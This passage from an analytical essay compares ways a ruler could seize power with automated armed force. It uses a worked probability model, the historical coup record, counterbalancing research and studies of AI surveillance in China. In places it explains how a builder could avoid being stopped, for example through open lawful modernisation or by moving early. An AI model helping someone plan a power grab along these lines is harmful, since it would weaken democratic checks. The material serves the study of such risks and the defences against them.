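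A ruler who seizes power before automating force faces a commitment problem. He needs his enforcers now and may sincerely mean to reward them, but everyone can see that he will soon be able to break his word safely. In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) study a related problem, in which an army that an elite has built for repression may turn against that elite. According to McMahon and Slantchev, they also argue that armies have reason to block a move to democracy because an elected government cannot promise not to cut them back. McMahon and Slantchev doubt this, because nobody can disband an army overnight, and the continuing danger of a coup should keep the government paying its soldiers. Their objection also applies to a ruler who seizes power first, but only until the machines are strong enough to defeat the army.

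A ruler could also try to make his promise believable by paying in advance. In Myerson's model, an absolute ruler has to pay each new captain the wage divided by *λ* up front, or five periods' wages in the example. Paying 30 captains would cost 375, more than four times the ruler's income per period. A ruler rich from AI might afford it, though officers would want the money kept where he could not take it back. Sharing control of the machines would be more convincing. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other members of the elite access to the state. By that standard, holding one of two keys needed to activate the robots might reassure a general, but a grand title would not.

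A ruler's old comrades may not need such guarantees. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine find that regimes founded in rebellion usually last a long time, and they attribute this to power-sharing between the leader and his commanders. The leader has to give the commanders control to win battles during a long war, and their shared history makes the arrangement credible afterwards. A seize-first ruler who came to power this way might keep his commanders' trust well into the transition window. But automation would take away the commanders' control over troops, which is part of that arrangement.

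### Acting before the balance shifts

Enforcers who do not believe the promise have a reason to act while they are still strong. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell (not the Powell who counted coups) explains why such conflicts happen even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is. Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is always a deal that both would prefer to fighting. The deal can fail if one side is about to become much stronger, because that side cannot commit to honoring it afterwards. The declining side may then use force to secure its share while it still can, and Powell includes coups and civil wars among the ways to do so.

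In his simplest case, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the value at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning a fight goes up by Δ between one round of bargaining and the next. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side fights when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If fighting would destroy a fifth of the value, the threshold is a shift of 25 percentage points in a single round. If the shift is smaller, the rising side can offer enough each round to keep the peace.

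In the seize-first order, the ruler gains power over time and the enforcers lose it. Suppose he replaces one unit at a time, and each replacement raises his chance of defeating the rest by 10 percentage points. No single step crosses the threshold for revolt, but together they leave the enforcers with no bargaining power. Replacing the whole capital garrison in one weekend might cross it. The commitment problem therefore does not guarantee a revolt, and a patient ruler may avoid one. Powell's model also treats each side as a single actor. Real officers would have to coordinate, as they do in a coup, so they may tolerate a larger shift in power than the formula implies.

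In the automate-first order, the rising side is the person building the force, and the declining side is whoever would be at his mercy once he finished, such as the legislature, the generals, rival companies or foreign governments. They too have a reason to act early, and doing so may be much less destructive, since a legislature that cancels a contract does far less damage than an army that fights the ruler's guard. If stopping the build-up destroyed only a twentieth of the value at stake, a shift in power of about 5 points would justify it.

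A build-up of force is easier to deter when rivals can see it coming. Nuno Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises a model he developed with Alexandre Debs in which the weaker state chooses whether to arm. If the choice is perfectly visible, peace always prevails, because the state knows that a large build-up would provoke an attack and doesn't try. If the build-up might go undetected, the state is tempted to arm in secret, so that its rivals find out too late to stop it. Rivals who know this may attack on suspicion alone, and Debs and Monteiro give the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. Within a country, the equivalent would be a government seizing a robotics company on weak evidence of a secret build-up, which would itself be an abuse of power.

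### A worked comparison

The commitment problem gives people a reason to resist in both orders, so the comparison depends on how likely they are to succeed and for how long they have the chance. The following illustration appears in none of these papers, and its numbers are invented. It assumes that automating enough force takes *T* months in either order. In the seize-first order, the human seizure works with probability *s*, and the ruler then faces a constant monthly risk *r* that defection brings him down before the machines are ready. In the automate-first order, there is a constant monthly risk *h* that someone stops the build-up, and the seizure works with probability *a* once the machines are ready. The chances of success are:

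- seize-first: *s* × e^(−*rT*)
- automate-first: *a* × e^(−*hT*)

Each exponential term is the probability of getting through *T* months without the event that ends the attempt. Myerson models the wait for the next challenger the same way.

Let *s* = 0.5, *r* = 0.02, *a* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.05. If automation takes 24 months, seizing power first succeeds 31% of the time and automating first 27%. If it takes 12 months, the figures are 39% and 49%. The two orders are equally likely to succeed when *T* = ln(*a*/*s*)/(*h* − *r*), or about 19.6 months. Automating first is more likely to succeed only if automation takes less time than that. The table shows how the results differ when some of these values change.

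| Change from the starting numbers | 12 months: seize-first / automate-first | 24 months: seize-first / automate-first | Orders are level at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% / 49% | 31% / 27% | 19.6 months |
| *h* falls to 0.03 | 39% / 63% | 31% / 44% | 58.8 months |
| *s* rises to 0.8 | 63% / 49% | 50% / 27% | 3.9 months |
| *s* rises to 0.8 and *h* falls to 0.03 | 63% / 63% | 50% / 44% | 11.8 months |
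| *r* rises to 0.05 | 27% / 49% | 15% / 27% | Never; automate-first is always ahead |

Each parameter reflects a different check on power. The value of *s* depends on the soldiers and commanders who can refuse on the day of the seizure. Judging by the record of self-coups, it may be closer to 0.8 for a sitting leader. The value of *r* depends on the enforcers, officials and workers who can withdraw their cooperation afterwards. It rises if they realise that the ruler means to replace them and can tell one another, and falls if surveillance stops them from communicating. Auditors, legislators, journalists and rivals determine *h*. The value of *a* depends on whether the machines work and obey, and whether the remaining human units stand aside.

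Because the monthly risks accumulate, adding one percentage point to *r* or *h* cuts the chance of success in that order by about a fifth over 24 months. To get the same result on the day of the seizure, *s* would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.39. Delay lowers the chance of success in both orders, but more for the builder, because *h* is larger than *r*. Slowing the production of armed robots therefore gives the checks on a build-up more time to work, but it also makes seizing power first relatively more attractive.

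### Missing pieces of the illustration

The least realistic assumption is that the risks are constant. In practice, *r* would probably rise when the robot factories opened and fall as the machines arrived. Changing risks are easy to include because only their total matters. A risk of 0.01 a month for one year and 0.03 a month for the next gives the same 31% as 0.02 a month throughout.

Partial automation makes more difference. If a ruler needs only enough machines to hold the capital, and has them after 12 months, the risk of defection may be small after that. His chance of success would be close to 39%, even if automating the whole army takes two years. A builder can also act before his force is complete. Suppose that after 12 months his half-finished force has a 70% chance of taking power, compared with 90% for the complete force a year later. Moving early gives him a 38% chance overall,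 against 27% if he waits. A high *h* may therefore lead a builder to act early, when more human soldiers can still refuse.

The formulas also treat the two orders as separate, but a builder who commands troops can fall back on them. If parliament is about to cancel his robots, he can try an ordinary seizure, which succeeds with probability *s*. Stopping a build-up would then be dangerous unless the human army was likely to refuse him. Rivals building their own forces could raise *h* if they expose one another, or lower *a* if their machines resist. *T* may also differ between the two orders. A ruler who has already seized the state can direct its budget towards robots, but engineers may leave the country and foreign suppliers may stop selling to him.

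A plotter also cares about the consequences of failure. A failed seizure can end in prison or execution, whereas a build-up that parliament halts in its first year may look like an expensive procurement mistake. Someone with time to spare might therefore accept slightly worse odds to automate first, especially if he can try again, but a president who expects to lose the next election cannot wait two years for machines.

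### Open modernisation by a head of state

A head of state has the best opportunity to lower *h* because he can build the force in public. He can put the robots in the defence budget, cite a foreign threat and ask the legislature to approve the money. Every step can be lawful, so an auditor looking for a hidden programme will find nothing, and officers who would report a secret arsenal may welcome new equipment. In the table, lowering *h* from 0.05 to 0.03 raises the chance of success over 24 months from 27% to 44%. If *h* fell to 0.02, the same as *r*, automate-first would have the higher chance of success however long the build-up took.

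This seems to conflict with Debs and Monteiro's finding that rivals would stop a visible build-up, so none happens. But the rivals in their model know that the build-up threatens them. Legislators who can see every robot may still not know whether the president will use them against an invader or against parliament. If the president said openly that the machines would obey only him, his intentions would be much clearer, and *h* should rise, provided the people he had alarmed could still act.

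A president who modernises in response to a real foreign threat may face less resistance from both generals and legislators. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, such a threat makes the human army more loyal. Legislators who think the threat is real will not want to cancel the robots, but they can set conditions on who commands them. If orders to use the robots at home needed the consent of several institutions, the programme could go ahead with *h* unchanged, and the president's *a* would fall.

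## What past coups show about taking and holding power

The worked comparison used guesses for how often a human seizure of power succeeds and how quickly enforcers turn on a new ruler. Past coups offer some evidence on both. People have tried to take power with soldiers several hundred times since 1950, and a few rulers have replaced one armed force with another.

### The coup record

Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and became rarer afterwards, but 12 of the 18 from 2003 onwards succeeded. Researchers with somewhat different rules get similar totals. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares six datasets, whose success rates work out at 40% to 51%.

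These rates cover only coup attempts that were carried out openly. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from earlier lists and rejected more than 800, including 167 in which nobody had visibly tried to take control. Most of the 167 were plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression. Excluding them makes the data more reliable, but it also removes real conspiracies that ended when someone talked or backed out. A plotter's chances at the planning stage must therefore be worse than one in two, though we can't tell from these data how much worse.

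Success rates also differed greatly by the position of the coup's leaders. Albrecht and colleagues studied 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Elite officers, who already belonged to the ruling group as defence ministers, chiefs of staff or junta members, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for all other officers and soldiers.

If these figures replace *s* = 0.5 in the worked comparison and everything else stays the same, automating first improves an insider's odds only if automation takes less than about five and a half months. For an outsider, the limit is nearly 38 months. The real gap may be smaller, since junior officers may accept worse odds than generals do. Still, it suggests that the people best placed to seize power with human forces have the least reason to automate first.

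### Why a few battalions can be enough

Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, as Forethought claims. In May 1961 Park Chung-hee took Seoul with roughly 3,600 men from an army of about 600,000. In April 1980 seventeen enlisted soldiers killed Liberia's president in his mansion, and their leader, Samuel Doe, ruled for the next ten years. But forces of similar size have also failed, so the number of troops evidently does not settle the outcome. More than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied central Tokyo in February 1936 and surrendered within days.

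For *Seizing power*, Singh interviewed coup participants for 300 hours, compiled a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, and examined ten coups in Ghana from 1967 to 1981. He groups the Ghanaian coups by whether they came from the top, middle or bottom of the army, and each group has different ways of convincing everyone else that it has already won. Generals can gather the other commanders and announce that all of them have agreed. As Davidson explained on AXRP, if nobody in the room objects, each commander takes the silence as confirmation that the others agree. Colonels and majors command fighting units but cannot summon the generals, so they depend more on a convincing broadcast. Ordinary soldiers lack both the authority and the contacts, which fits their poor record in coups.

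Singh's interviews also help explain why most coups involve little fighting. Officers told him they would not sacrifice their men to a lost cause, and they were reluctant to fire on fellow soldiers, The Strategy Bridge reports. A few battalions can therefore win even if they are too weak to defeat the rest of the army, as long as the rest of the army doesn't fight them.

Critics think Singh gives too little weight to what officers believe about the government. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that seven of the eight cases Singh studied closely come from one country and that his data leave out everything before 1950. In the Tokyo revolt, undecided officers were beginning to lean towards the rebels when the emperor ordered the army to crush them, and after that nobody with influence could support them. Orbach also points to Turkey in 2016, where rebels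 took over a major television station but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone. The Strategy Bridge cites a case from Singh's own material. In 1967 a small group of Ghanaian plotters controlled the messages well enough to confuse the senior officers, but loyal mid-ranking officers then arrested them.

The coordination account can still be right despite these objections, but it has to include the fact that an officer guessing what his colleagues will do will consider whether they regard the government as legitimate. In a country where nearly everyone in uniform expects the others to obey the constitution, a few battalions would struggle to convince them that a coup had already succeeded.

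The battalion figure may not carry over directly to machines. When a battalion moves, other officers learn that several hundred people and their commander have agreed to take part, and may infer that others elsewhere have too. A column of robots shows only that whoever controls them gave an order. Because this is weaker evidence of wide support, a plotter would have to impress the rest of the army with the robots' fighting strength. The plotter might then need more force than past plotters did, unless human units believed they could not beat the machines.

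### Refusal on the day

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops and police to the National Assembly, which has the constitutional power to end it. Prosecutors later said he had deployed about 1,600 soldiers and 3,100 police. Legislators climbed over fences, and their staff blocked doorways with furniture. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to lift martial law. Yoon complied before dawn, about six hours after the declaration.

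The soldiers probably had the strength to prevent the vote. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that he received an order to pull legislators out of the building, and that he told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to it. The head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon personally gave him a similar order, which he did not carry out. People can also obstruct a self-coup without knowing about it, by doing their jobs properly, as another officer did when he held up the special forces' helicopters because nobody had given him a reason to let them into restricted airspace.

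The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025. It credited the quick end of martial law to citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. In February 2026 a Seoul district court sentenced him at first instance to life in prison for leading an insurrection. His lawful command of the army was enough to send troops to parliament, but not to make them drag out its members.

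The Soviet plotters of August 1991 had even more support. The defence minister, the head of the KGB and the interior minister all took part, and about 4,000 troops with several hundred tanks entered Moscow. The Strategy Bridge calls the case a puzzle because the coup failed despite the military leadership's support. On Orbach's reading of Singh, Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, and his allies won by persuading the army and the public that officers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey and cancelled the attack on the Russian parliament at the last moment.

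During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, commanders of the KGB's elite Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and some tank crews went over to Yeltsin. But most of the soldiers in the city never had to choose whether to obey, because the plotters lost confidence before giving the order to attack. Plotters with machines they trusted would have had less reason to hesitate.

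### Refusal afterwards

The Kapp Putsch in Germany failed even though the army did not stop it. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, and General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin with a naval brigade of about 5,000 men. Two weeks earlier, the government had ordered the brigade to disband, so these enforcers acted before they lost their position. Hans von Seeckt, one of the army's most senior officers, refused to send troops against them, and the ministers fled the capital.

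Kapp then found he could not govern. The Social Democrats and the trade unions called a general strike, which some 12 million workers joined, including railwaymen and printers. Senior civil servants would not take his orders, and the central bank refused to pay out money on his signature. He resigned after four days, defeated by civilians who refused to cooperate even though his soldiers had done what he asked.

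General Ignatius Acheampong seized power in Ghana in 1972 and held it for six years, until strikes by doctors, lawyers and other professionals helped convince his fellow officers to remove him in July 1978. His successor, General Fred Akuffo, promised elections. On 4 June 1979, two weeks before the vote, junior soldiers overthrew Akuffo and put Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings in charge. Brittain explains in *Ghana's Precarious Revolution* that ordinary soldiers were as poor as peasants and urban workers but lived close enough to the senior officers to see how they exploited others. The new junta executed three former heads of state, let the election go ahead and handed power to civilians in September.

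This is probably the Ghanaian handover that Davidson had in mind. His explanation was that soldiers belong to the society they rule, so a government that everyone else has stopped cooperating with eventually loses the soldiers too. But the soldiers' revolt did not secure constitutional rule, as Rawlings seized power again at the end of 1981.

| Attempt | How far it got | Who refused | What automated force could have changed |
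|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 | Six hours; troops inside parliament | Officers and soldiers; legislators who got in to vote | Machines could have cleared the chamber before the vote |
| Moscow, 1991 | Three days; tanks in the streets | Special forces, some tank crews | Machines could have stormed the parliament, leaving the plotters with hostile republics and a failing economy |
| Berlin, 1920 | Four days; capital occupied | Civil servants, bank officials, strikers | Very little, because the soldiers had obeyed |
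| Ghana, 1972–79 | Several years in government | Professionals, then officers, then ordinary soldiers | Machines could have protected Acheampong from his army, but they could not have treated patients |

Automated force would therefore have removed the main obstacle in Seoul and perhaps in Moscow, but a ruler who automated only force might still fail as Kapp did.

### How much defection explains

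In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They estimated that a nonviolent campaign was about 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected.

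That figure is probably a ratio of odds, because a ratio of probabilities would mean that campaigns without defections failed at least 98% of the time. If 30% of campaigns without defections succeed, odds 46 times higher would mean a 95% success rate with defections, which is still a large difference.

Some of the causation must run from success to defection, because soldiers who side with the likely winner will defect from a government that is already collapsing. Researchers have also disputed the data. Fabrice Lehoucq argued in 2016, from Central American cases, that the dataset misses failed nonviolent campaigns. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that it omits many other campaigns and doesn't clearly separate disciplined nonviolence from rioting, and that correcting these problems weakens the case for nonviolence. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded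 since 2010.

The criticisms mostly concern whether nonviolence works better than violence. They are less of a problem for the narrower claim that governments seldom survive when their enforcers change sides. That claim matters most for comparing the two orders, but the figure of 46 doesn't measure how much safety a country loses when machines replace its soldiers.

### Replacing the force that took power

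The nearest historical parallel to the seize-first order is a ruler who takes power with one force and then relies on another. Hitler became chancellor lawfully in January 1933, but the SA, the Nazi party's militia, carried out much of the violence he used to destroy the opposition over the following months. By 1934 the SA had around three million members. Its leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted it to absorb the regular army, which the Treaty of Versailles had limited to 100,000 men.

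On 30 June 1934 the SS, then much smaller than the SA, began killing Röhm, other SA leaders and some of Hitler's political opponents. At least 85 people died. The army provided weapons and transport. The SA's members were about to go on leave for July, and with their leaders dead or under arrest they did not fight back.

Three million SA men lost their place in the regime over one weekend, which suggests that numbers give little protection to people who have no warning and no way to act together. But Hitler could do this only because the army and the SS cooperated. The army got rid of a rival, and the SS gained its independence from the SA. Hitler then depended on the army and the SS instead. Machines could end this sequence, because a ruler who had replaced the last human force with them would not depend on another group of armed men.

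Iran's new rulers only partly replaced the army they inherited. The army's declaration of neutrality in February 1979 sealed the revolution's victory, but the revolutionaries did not trust the officers the Shah had appointed. They founded the Revolutionary Guards that spring, dismissed thousands of army personnel and, in July 1980, uncovered a coup plot based around an air base. When Iraq invaded two months later, the government needed the army it had been dismantling, and it even released imprisoned pilots to fly. Iran has kept both the army and the Guards ever since. A foreign enemy can thus keep a transition window open for decades, because a ruler cannot safely dismiss soldiers he needs at the border.

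Jun Koga Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (2017) that dictators purge rivals when those rivals are least able to retaliate, not when a coup seems most likely, because a purge can itself provoke a coup. One such period is shortly after a dictator has taken power in a coup, so rulers who arrived that way tend to purge early.

A seize-first ruler who follows this pattern would remove the most dangerous officers in the first months, long before any machines were ready. The risk *r* in the worked comparison would start high and fall well before automation was complete. The ruler would still need human enforcers to carry out the purge, and those who survived it would know that he had removed their colleagues once he no longer needed them.

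### Building a separate force before moving

Sudan and Russia are human parallels to the automate-first order, because in each country someone built up a separate armed force before any attempt on power. Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's president, formed the Rapid Support Forces in 2013 from militias that had fought in Darfur. He used them and their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, as a counterweight to the army. In April 2019, during mass protests against his government, the army and the Rapid Support Forces removed him together. In 2021 the two forces pushed aside the civilians they had shared power with.

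The army then wanted to merge the Rapid Support Forces into its own ranks within two years, while Dagalo's side wanted to take ten. Dagalo would have lost his power in the merger, and he would have had little reason to rely on a promise of good treatment afterwards. War broke out between the two forces in April 2023 and drove more than ten million people from their homes.

Wagner, a Russian mercenary company led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, faced a similar deadline. The defence ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with the regular military by 1 July 2023. On 24 June Prigozhin's men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. They shot down several aircraft. The army's ground units mostly stood aside, and very few joined the mutiny. Prigozhin turned back the same day under a deal brokered by Belarus's president, and he died in a plane crash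 two months later.

Both forces had a commander with ambitions of his own, so the ruler who paid for them could not count on them. An automated force would have no commander like Dagalo, but anyone able to redirect the machines could end up in his position. A head of state who buys robots from a company led by a hostile chief executive might repeat Bashir's mistake of relying on a force that someone else could turn against him.

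Each conflict began when the state tried to absorb a force that was already strong. A government would be doing the same if it challenged a company's private build-up only after the machines were ready.

### What rival forces do to coups

Rulers have long kept presidential guards, militarised police and militias to protect themselves from their own armies, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin tested whether it works in a 2018 article and in her book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on the security forces of 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. She found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed where the ruler has a force to rival the army. The plotters cannot simply order it to stand down, and its members have reason to resist because a new government may disband them.

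But De Bruin found no sign that existing counterweights discourage officers from attempting a coup. Creating a new one makes an attempt more likely in the following year, since regular officers resent losing money and status to it. Counterweights can also turn a failed coup into a civil war by giving both sides the means to keep fighting.

A president who openly formed a robot guard outside the army would be creating a new counterweight, and De Bruin's findings suggest that the danger to him would be greatest early on. The worked comparison assumes a constant risk of 0.05 a month that someone stops the build-up. If the risk were instead 0.07 a month in the first year and 0.03 in the second, the chance of getting through both years would be the same, but a builder who survived the first would have a 70% chance of surviving the second, rather than 55%. People who want to stop such a build-up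 may therefore lose much of their opportunity within a year.

An army coup would be a terrible way to stop a president from building an automated force. The officers in De Bruin's result are resentful and may have no interest in protecting parliament, and the president could use a failed coup as an excuse to build faster. In a working democracy, the better hope is that legislators and courts act during the same early period.

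A president could also avoid the provocation by giving the machines to the army's own brigades, since this would create no new rival force. De Bruin's data cannot show how armies would respond, because rulers have never before been able to replace soldiers with machines inside the soldiers' own units.

Counterweights can protect a constitution as well as a ruler. If provincial governors, a parliament or a court controlled some of the automated force, a president attempting a self-coup would face defenders he could not order to stand down. De Bruin studied coups against rulers, so this is an extrapolation, but the mechanism should be similar. Dividing control this way would also carry the risk of prolonged fighting.

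### Where the record is thin

Very few of these cases come from rich democracies. More than 90% of coups have taken place under non-democratic governments, according to LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*. Powell and Thyne found only 12 attempts in Europe in six decades, four of them successful. Recent coups have been concentrated in Africa, where ADF, a magazine on African security, counts 11 countries with military takeovers since 2020. In response to the latest coups, UNDP (2026), the United Nations' development agency, urges better public services and more credible government, but the problems these would address are less acute in South Korea or the United States.

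On AXRP, Davidson read the evidence as showing that mature democracies are fairly safe from military coups and less safe from executive ones. The claim about military coups rests on how rarely anyone attempts one, perhaps because officers expect that nobody would follow them. South Korea is the clearest recent test of the claim about executive coups in a rich democracy, but one night is little evidence, and a colonel's decision at a bridge might have gone the other way.

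The data are also unsettled. Jonathan Powell, who still maintains the coup list with Thyne, tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions would follow. These changes may shift the totals, but they are unlikely to move the rate far from about one half.

No coup on any list involves automated force, and the closest substitute may be force from abroad. In Benin in December 2025, an attempted coup failed after regional troops and Nigeria's air force intervened, according to ADF. Foreign pilots do not have to guess which side local soldiers will choose, and they have no career in the local army to protect. Like obedient machines, they can act while everyone else is still deciding. In Benin they acted on orders to support the elected government.

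## Surveillance and the number of people needed to rule

A ruler who doubts his own soldiers can seldom call in foreign troops, but he can usually watch his population. If he finds his opponents before they gather, he may never have to risk soldiers refusing an order to fire on a crowd. How many fewer enforcers he needs depends on which parts of their work surveillance technology can do.

Repression involves finding opponents, deciding what to do about them and physically stopping them. Software helps more with some of these tasks than others, as a case from China shows. In June 2022, depositors set out for Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, to protest after several rural banks froze their savings. Officials there turned the travellers' Covid health codes red in a phone app, and only people with green codes could move around freely. The city later admitted that 1,317 depositors had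 received red codes improperly, and it punished five officials. In July about a thousand depositors protested in Zhengzhou anyway, and a large group of men in plain clothes beat them and dragged them away.

Even the codes needed people to enforce them. Bernot and Trevaskes describe community volunteers and security staff checking residents' codes in person.

| Task | What AI can take over | Who is still needed |
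|---|---|---|
| Finding opponents | Matching faces, reading messages, linking journeys and purchases | Informants where there are no sensors; staff who check the matches |
| Deciding what to do | Ranking suspects, proposing patrols, choosing routine penalties | Officials who set the goals and approve serious measures |
| Physically stopping them | Cancelling tickets, passes and payments | Police or soldiers, for anyone who turns up anyway |

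### Facial recognition, protests and police hiring

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities prevent unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and matched them with government purchasing records. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest led local police to sign about 0.2 standard deviations more contracts for facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

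This shows that the police expected the technology to work. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether it did, because police buy AI where unrest is common, so simply comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading. When there is unrest somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or poor visibility affect whether it also breaks out in a particular prefecture, the level of government between county and province. The researchers checked whether weather favourable to unrest produced less of it where the police already owned more AI.

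One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. The estimate for AI without cameras is less certain, since it is significant at the 5% level in only two of four versions. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

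Police forces that bought more AI hired fewer officers a year later and gave a larger share of the new recruits desk jobs. The drop was small. One standard deviation more AI contracts meant roughly six fewer recruits in a prefecture that hired 59 in an average year, and this estimate just misses statistical significance at the 5% level. A force that recruited a tenth fewer officers each year would take a generation of retirements to shrink by a tenth. Facial recognition seems to have replaced some patrols while creating work for people who interpret its output.

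### More money for the police

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied an earlier system, the Golden Shield Project. Its first phase, completed in 2005, gave local police population databases and identity scanners in places such as hotels and stations. If a petitioner on the blacklist books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who still have to send officers to stop the journey.

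About 40 prefectures won awards from the security ministry for finishing this phase on time. Xu found that counties in these prefectures spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts after 2005 than counties elsewhere. A second method, which allows for the possibility that repressive counties adopted the system sooner, gives 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Neither figure includes most of the cost of the system itself, which the central government paid.

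In the second phase, between 2008 and 2012, the government tried out networks of street cameras in about 660 counties. Each of these counties then detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year. Xu describes this as almost a doubling, since the average across all counties was 0.13. The gap had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most of the dissidents by then, or that people had learned to hide.

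Xu's explanation is that dictators usually can't tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied, so they buy off the dissatisfied with welfare and public services. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper. Spending on welfare and agriculture did grow more slowly in the counties that finished the surveillance system early, and the shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra security spending. So the system reduced what the government had to spend on public goodwill, but it gave the police more work.

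These findings are compatible with a fall in police hiring. A force can cost more while recruiting fewer people, especially if it employs more skilled staff. Xu's spending data also end in 2007, years before the purchases that Beraja and colleagues studied, and neither study counts a county's total number of enforcers. Xu argues that digital surveillance needs fewer human agents than older surveillance and so reduces a dictator's reliance on the military and the risk of a coup, but he offers this as an implication for others to test.

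### Informants and the Stasi

The political scientist Pei (2023), in *The Sentinel State*, doubts that technology is what holds the Chinese system together. He estimates in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024) that 9.8 to 15.4 million people, or 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, act as informants, mostly without pay. This estimate excludes the more specialised informants whom the police recruit, such as university students and taxi drivers (WBUR, *Inside China's citizen spy network*, 2024).

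The professional side is much smaller. According to The Diplomat (2024), China has about 2 million uniformed police, and its main domestic security bureau probably has about 100,000 agents. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million. At that ratio, China's secret police would number 8.4 million.

China manages with fewer because the Communist Party can give the work to universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies, and has enough power over people's lives to make them cooperate. Pei therefore thinks that other governments can import the cameras but not the system. A ruler who has just seized power may be able to buy facial recognition within months, but he cannot quickly build an organisation that reaches into every workplace. Without one, he would miss whatever the technology misses, and Pei notes that people can evade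 much of it by simple means.

The Chinese system also works best when few people need watching. Pei estimates that the two main blacklists contain 7.3 to 12.7 million names. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Doing this for everyone on the lists would take 37 to 64 million watchers. If an economic slump drove another 1% of the population to protest, Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed.

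East Germany's surveillance did not stop protest from spreading in 1989. Besides its full-time staff, the Stasi had roughly 189,000 informants that year, or a little over 1% of the population, which is close to Pei's upper estimate for China. In June it reported about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members. It knew who the members were and had informants in many of the groups. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Several thousand police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready, but local officials got no clear order from Berlin and let the march go ahead. In December crowds began occupying the Stasi's regional offices, and its armed staff did not use their weapons.

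More information would hardly have helped the regime, because the Stasi had already found the organised opponents, and most of the people who marched in October had done nothing by June that a file could have recorded as opposition. The regime also had other troubles, since the Soviet Union would not send troops to save it and thousands of East Germans were leaving through Hungary. But in Leipzig it lacked leaders willing to order a crackdown and enforcers they could trust to carry it out, and AI surveillance provides neither.

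Surveillance might have helped East Germany earlier. The counties in Xu's study arrested people while protests were still being planned. If East Germany had done that more ruthlessly in 1988, the marches might have started later or stayed smaller. A ruler could therefore use surveillance to delay the day when he needs his enforcers to use force, without being any safer when that day comes.

### Language models and the analysts

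Facial recognition gave desk officers more to interpret, and language models can now do part of that work. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber 2025) describes police using these models, especially those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie or a car that has been driven oddly in the past week. Police also use the models for advice on where to send patrols and how many officers an incident needs. China has about 700 million cameras, one for every two citizens, so people could never watch more than a tiny fraction of the footage.

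In March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced a city-management system that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Wuyishan and Yichang as the first cities to use it. Weber describes a hypothetical case in which, after a protest, an officer tells such a system to prevent another. The system identifies everyone who attended, bars them from public transport and sends their friends messages discrediting them. For now, people set the goals and approve the crucial decisions, and Chinese police describe their machines as "digital assistants, not digital deciders".

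Weber agrees with Pei that the system still needs people for physical enforcement. It can stop a train ticket from working, but it cannot send anyone to a person's home without human enforcers. Patrol robots may identify suspicious behaviour but may not arrest anyone. Weber also doubts that better technology would contain serious unrest. In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions spread through several cities after a fire in Ürümqi killed ten people. Two years later, tens of thousands of students began cycling 65 kilometres by night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, which surprised the authorities even though they had watched the craze grow for weeks.

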